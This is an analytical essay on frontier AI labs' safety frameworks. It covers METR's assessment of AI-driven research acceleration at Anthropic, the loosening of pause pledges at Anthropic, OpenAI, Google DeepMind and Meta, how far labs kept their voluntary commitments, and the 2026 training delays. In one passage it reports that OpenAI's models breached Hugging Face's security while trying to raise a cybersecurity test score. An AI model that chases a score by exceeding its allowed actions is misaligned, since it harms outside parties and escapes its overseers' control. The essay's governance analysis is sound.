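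Anthropic published another measure in a September post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, explain that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a weakness if the estimate is used to judge how far to trust those models.

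The 26% figure doesn't translate directly into either part of the threshold. It is far from replacing every researcher. If Claude completely took over 26% of the work and had no effect on the rest, people would finish the work about 1.35 times as fast, which is also well short of twice as fast. Claude presumably speeds up much of the other 74% too, but the figure doesn't measure that. The figure's rise over six months is probably more informative than its level.

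OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra in September did not extend to self-improvement.

### What an outsider could see from inside

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

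Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

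Stein-Perlman's objection about noisy benchmarks seems to apply here. A threshold of two falls inside the interval, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The policy does not make clear whether the comparison should include other companies.

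The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling, so the evidence on cause is probably strong enough for the policy, though not by scientific standards.

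METR also relied on evidence it found more informative than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation but would have preferred fewer redactions.

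Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and that someone looking only at released ones could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Some informed outsiders had also expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

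Cotra read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. That week, the company was still telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days later it announced that it had. Zinner points out that Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about a single model, while the announcement is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But this means that judging whether the threshold has been crossed now depends heavily on the company's forecast, which outsiders cannot test against a model they can use.

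Better tests may not soon show when a threshold has been crossed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at public models for METR later in November and found that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

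## How the pause pledges changed, and which promises were kept

Anthropic loosened its original pause pledge in October 2024 and dropped it in February 2026, so it no longer had a general duty to pause when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI R&D threshold.

### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. Mowshowitz quotes this line in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) to show how firm the promise sounded.

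The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

The October 2024 version replaced this with a footnote, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows alongside the old text. Under the new exception, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another AI developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the danger in that case. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government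 to regulate.

This exception was much broader because a commercial competitor could trigger it. Anthropic also no longer promised to consult governments before loosening its rules. Stein-Perlman thought the idea was fine but that the footnote conflated two situations. In his view, a company that stays behind the frontier can fairly say it adds little risk, but one trying to win the race would have to argue that the world is safer if it wins. He also wanted Anthropic to give a serious warning if it ever used the exception, for example by estimating how many deaths a year to expect from its models.

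Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. GovAI describes the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the duty to delay in only two cases: when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and when all rivals at its level are demonstrably safe. The first no longer applies once the company stops believing it has a significant lead. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay.

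The two duties leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic has two rivals a few months behind it, one with strong safeguards and one with weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead and not all of its rivals have strong safeguards. The leading labs are probably in a similar situation. The duties also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

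Anthropic softened this a little in April by adding that it might also pause in other situations. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the change as mostly a clarification.

The policy does make it harder to go ahead on the grounds that rivals are just as dangerous. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and decide what to do in response. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

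This is a real check, but both bodies belong to Anthropic's own governance. The policy does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

### Whether the other three labs retreated too

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. This is clearly true of Anthropic, but the other three cases differ.

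OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only if a model's risk was High or lower once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version still requires a halt at the Critical level, so the pledge still stands, but OpenAI weakened it by adding the competitor clause. That clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 footnote because it applies only if a rival has released a dangerous system, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival.

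In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or use additional protocols, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from crossing the threshold unprotected. One of the Index's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had since effectively voided this commitment. But the original wording already allowed an alternative to pausing, so the company gave up less than Anthropic did.

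In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. The Index's summary says Meta has backslid on this pledge but doesn't specify what Meta changed, so this part of the finding is the hardest to assess.

The panel's finding therefore seems broadly right, but "weakened or voided" covers very different changes. OpenAI added conditions to a pledge that still exists, while Anthropic replaced its pledge with a different kind of policy.

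### The case for dropping the pledge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." He argued that if competitors were racing ahead, Anthropic would probably lose its relevance without making the world safer. He denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

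In its own published assessment, Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But it had expected that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments and other companies. Instead, its models passed the quick tests for biological risk, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

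Anthropic also thought the next level of safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. It cited RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, had helped devise this type of policy in 2023 and said that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. He mainly wanted to get companies working urgently on safeguards, test rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He thought the policy worked best when it set a difficult but achievable target, as it did for protection against jailbreaks.

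Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next, higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models against state hackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down to a similar extent. He thought this prospect was bad for the company's risk assessments because staff would face constant pressure to conclude that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were good enough.

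Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals hire staff and raise money, but thought one of the leading companies would be in a better position to propose that everybody slow down. He did not rule out a unilateral pause later, but was not confident that anyone could specify the right conditions in advance.

The point about incentives is probably the strongest part of this defence. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold that was hard to measure and that it could plausibly have disputed for longer. It might have been more reluctant to do so if the announcement had obliged it to stop. But Anthropic also gave up much less by making the announcement than it would have under the old policy.

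GovAI's researchers initially viewed the rewrite negatively but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the competitor footnote, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the risk it was adding. They also valued the new risk reports, published every three to six months, because they cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. Anthropic's existing safeguards stayed in place.

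Reviewers for the Index credited Anthropic with outside reviews of its risk reports and yearly third-party checks on whether it follows its procedures. But the yearly checks do little to make up for the lost pledge, since Anthropic had already promised them in its 2025 policy.

### The critics' answer

One of the Index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". More broadly, the panel objected to any rule that a company can relax when its competitors do not follow similar practices. If every lab has such a rule, the first to cut its safeguards allows the others to cut theirs, and they end up in a race to the bottom.

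GovAI worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new transparency. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic's footnote, which is consistent with this kind of influence. But the timing doesn't show that one caused the other, and both companies face the same commercial pressure.

GovAI also thought that if, as Anthropic argued, no lab can realistically act alone, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. It suggested some easier unilateral promises too, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

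Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for its honesty, writing that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." But he thought Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. He suggested that Anthropic describe its new promises as intentions, since it had shown that it would change its commitments.

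Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so part of this dispute is about what its staff told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3.0, partly conceded the point. He said that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and included himself among those at fault.

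Thomas's concession seems important because almost nothing except reputation holds a company to a pause pledge. Nobody can sue Anthropic for changing a voluntary policy, so if it can break its word without much embarrassment, the pledge gives it little reason to get its safeguards ready.

### Rewritten before it came due, or broken in force

Anthropic did not break its pause pledge in the narrow sense, because it withdrew the pledge before declaring that a model had reached the higher thresholds. Version 3.0 took effect only eight and a half months before Anthropic announced that it had met its AI R&D threshold. The old policy called for security against state hackers at a similar threshold, two years of progress in one year. Under the old rules, Anthropic would probably have had to show that it had that security, stop, or use the footnote.

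Thomas said that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to Anthropic's staff by January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it. Outsiders who relied on the pledge during that year did not know that Anthropic was thinking about abandoning it.

Anthropic retired another promise even closer to its due date. Its 2023 policy required it to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped this requirement on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. The duty to define level 4 would have applied only weeks later, when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May. It also narrowed the level 3 security standard that month. Anthropic recorded both changes in the policy's changelog and may have had good reasons for them, but a promise is not much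 use if a company can drop it whenever it is about to become inconvenient.

Anthropic has already revised version 3.0 in a similar way. In February, it promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. In July, it narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted reports for the rest, because some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

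The promises that Anthropic seems to have broken while they were in force were smaller:

- **A late evaluation.** The 2023 policy required testing every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that the rule was awkward, because the company had to finish on time without knowing how long the tests would take. Anthropic later extended the interval to six months.
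- **A missing list.** Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic had promised to publish a list of security measures after RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND did so in May 2024, but five months later the list had not appeared. Anthropic did publish a non-binding description of its planned safeguards, which he welcomed.

Three days made no real difference to anyone's safety. The missing list seems more serious, because it would have given outsiders something specific to check.

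Studies of other voluntary commitments have found larger failures. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked in 2025 whether companies had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. It found that xAI had published a draft in February and promised a final version by 10 May, but missed that deadline.

In a peer-reviewed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies that scored zero may have had security measures they kept private. Still, it is worrying that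 companies disclose least about the safeguard that matters most for several AI R&D thresholds.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies became more willing to talk about slowing down in 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But each made this conditional on other major developers, including Chinese ones, stopping too. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

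Some labs did slow down on their own. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's models had caused the breach while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The pause was a response to an incident, whereas a pause pledge is meant to take effect before anything goes wrong.

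Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

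Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects from teams that advance its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The company will extend the delay to its next model if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

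The delay looks a lot like what Anthropic promised in 2023, before it withdrew the promise in February. The company decided that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model and held off training. But its current policy probably did not require the delay. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic did not have the clear lead that would trigger its duty to delay. In the passage announcing the delay, he gave outsiders no test for whether the company had met its higher standard.

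Amodei still opposes a full stop to AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. He also wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to Anthropic's original pledge, except that it would bind every company.

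It is hard to say how much the delay cost Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay is a weak test of whether it would.
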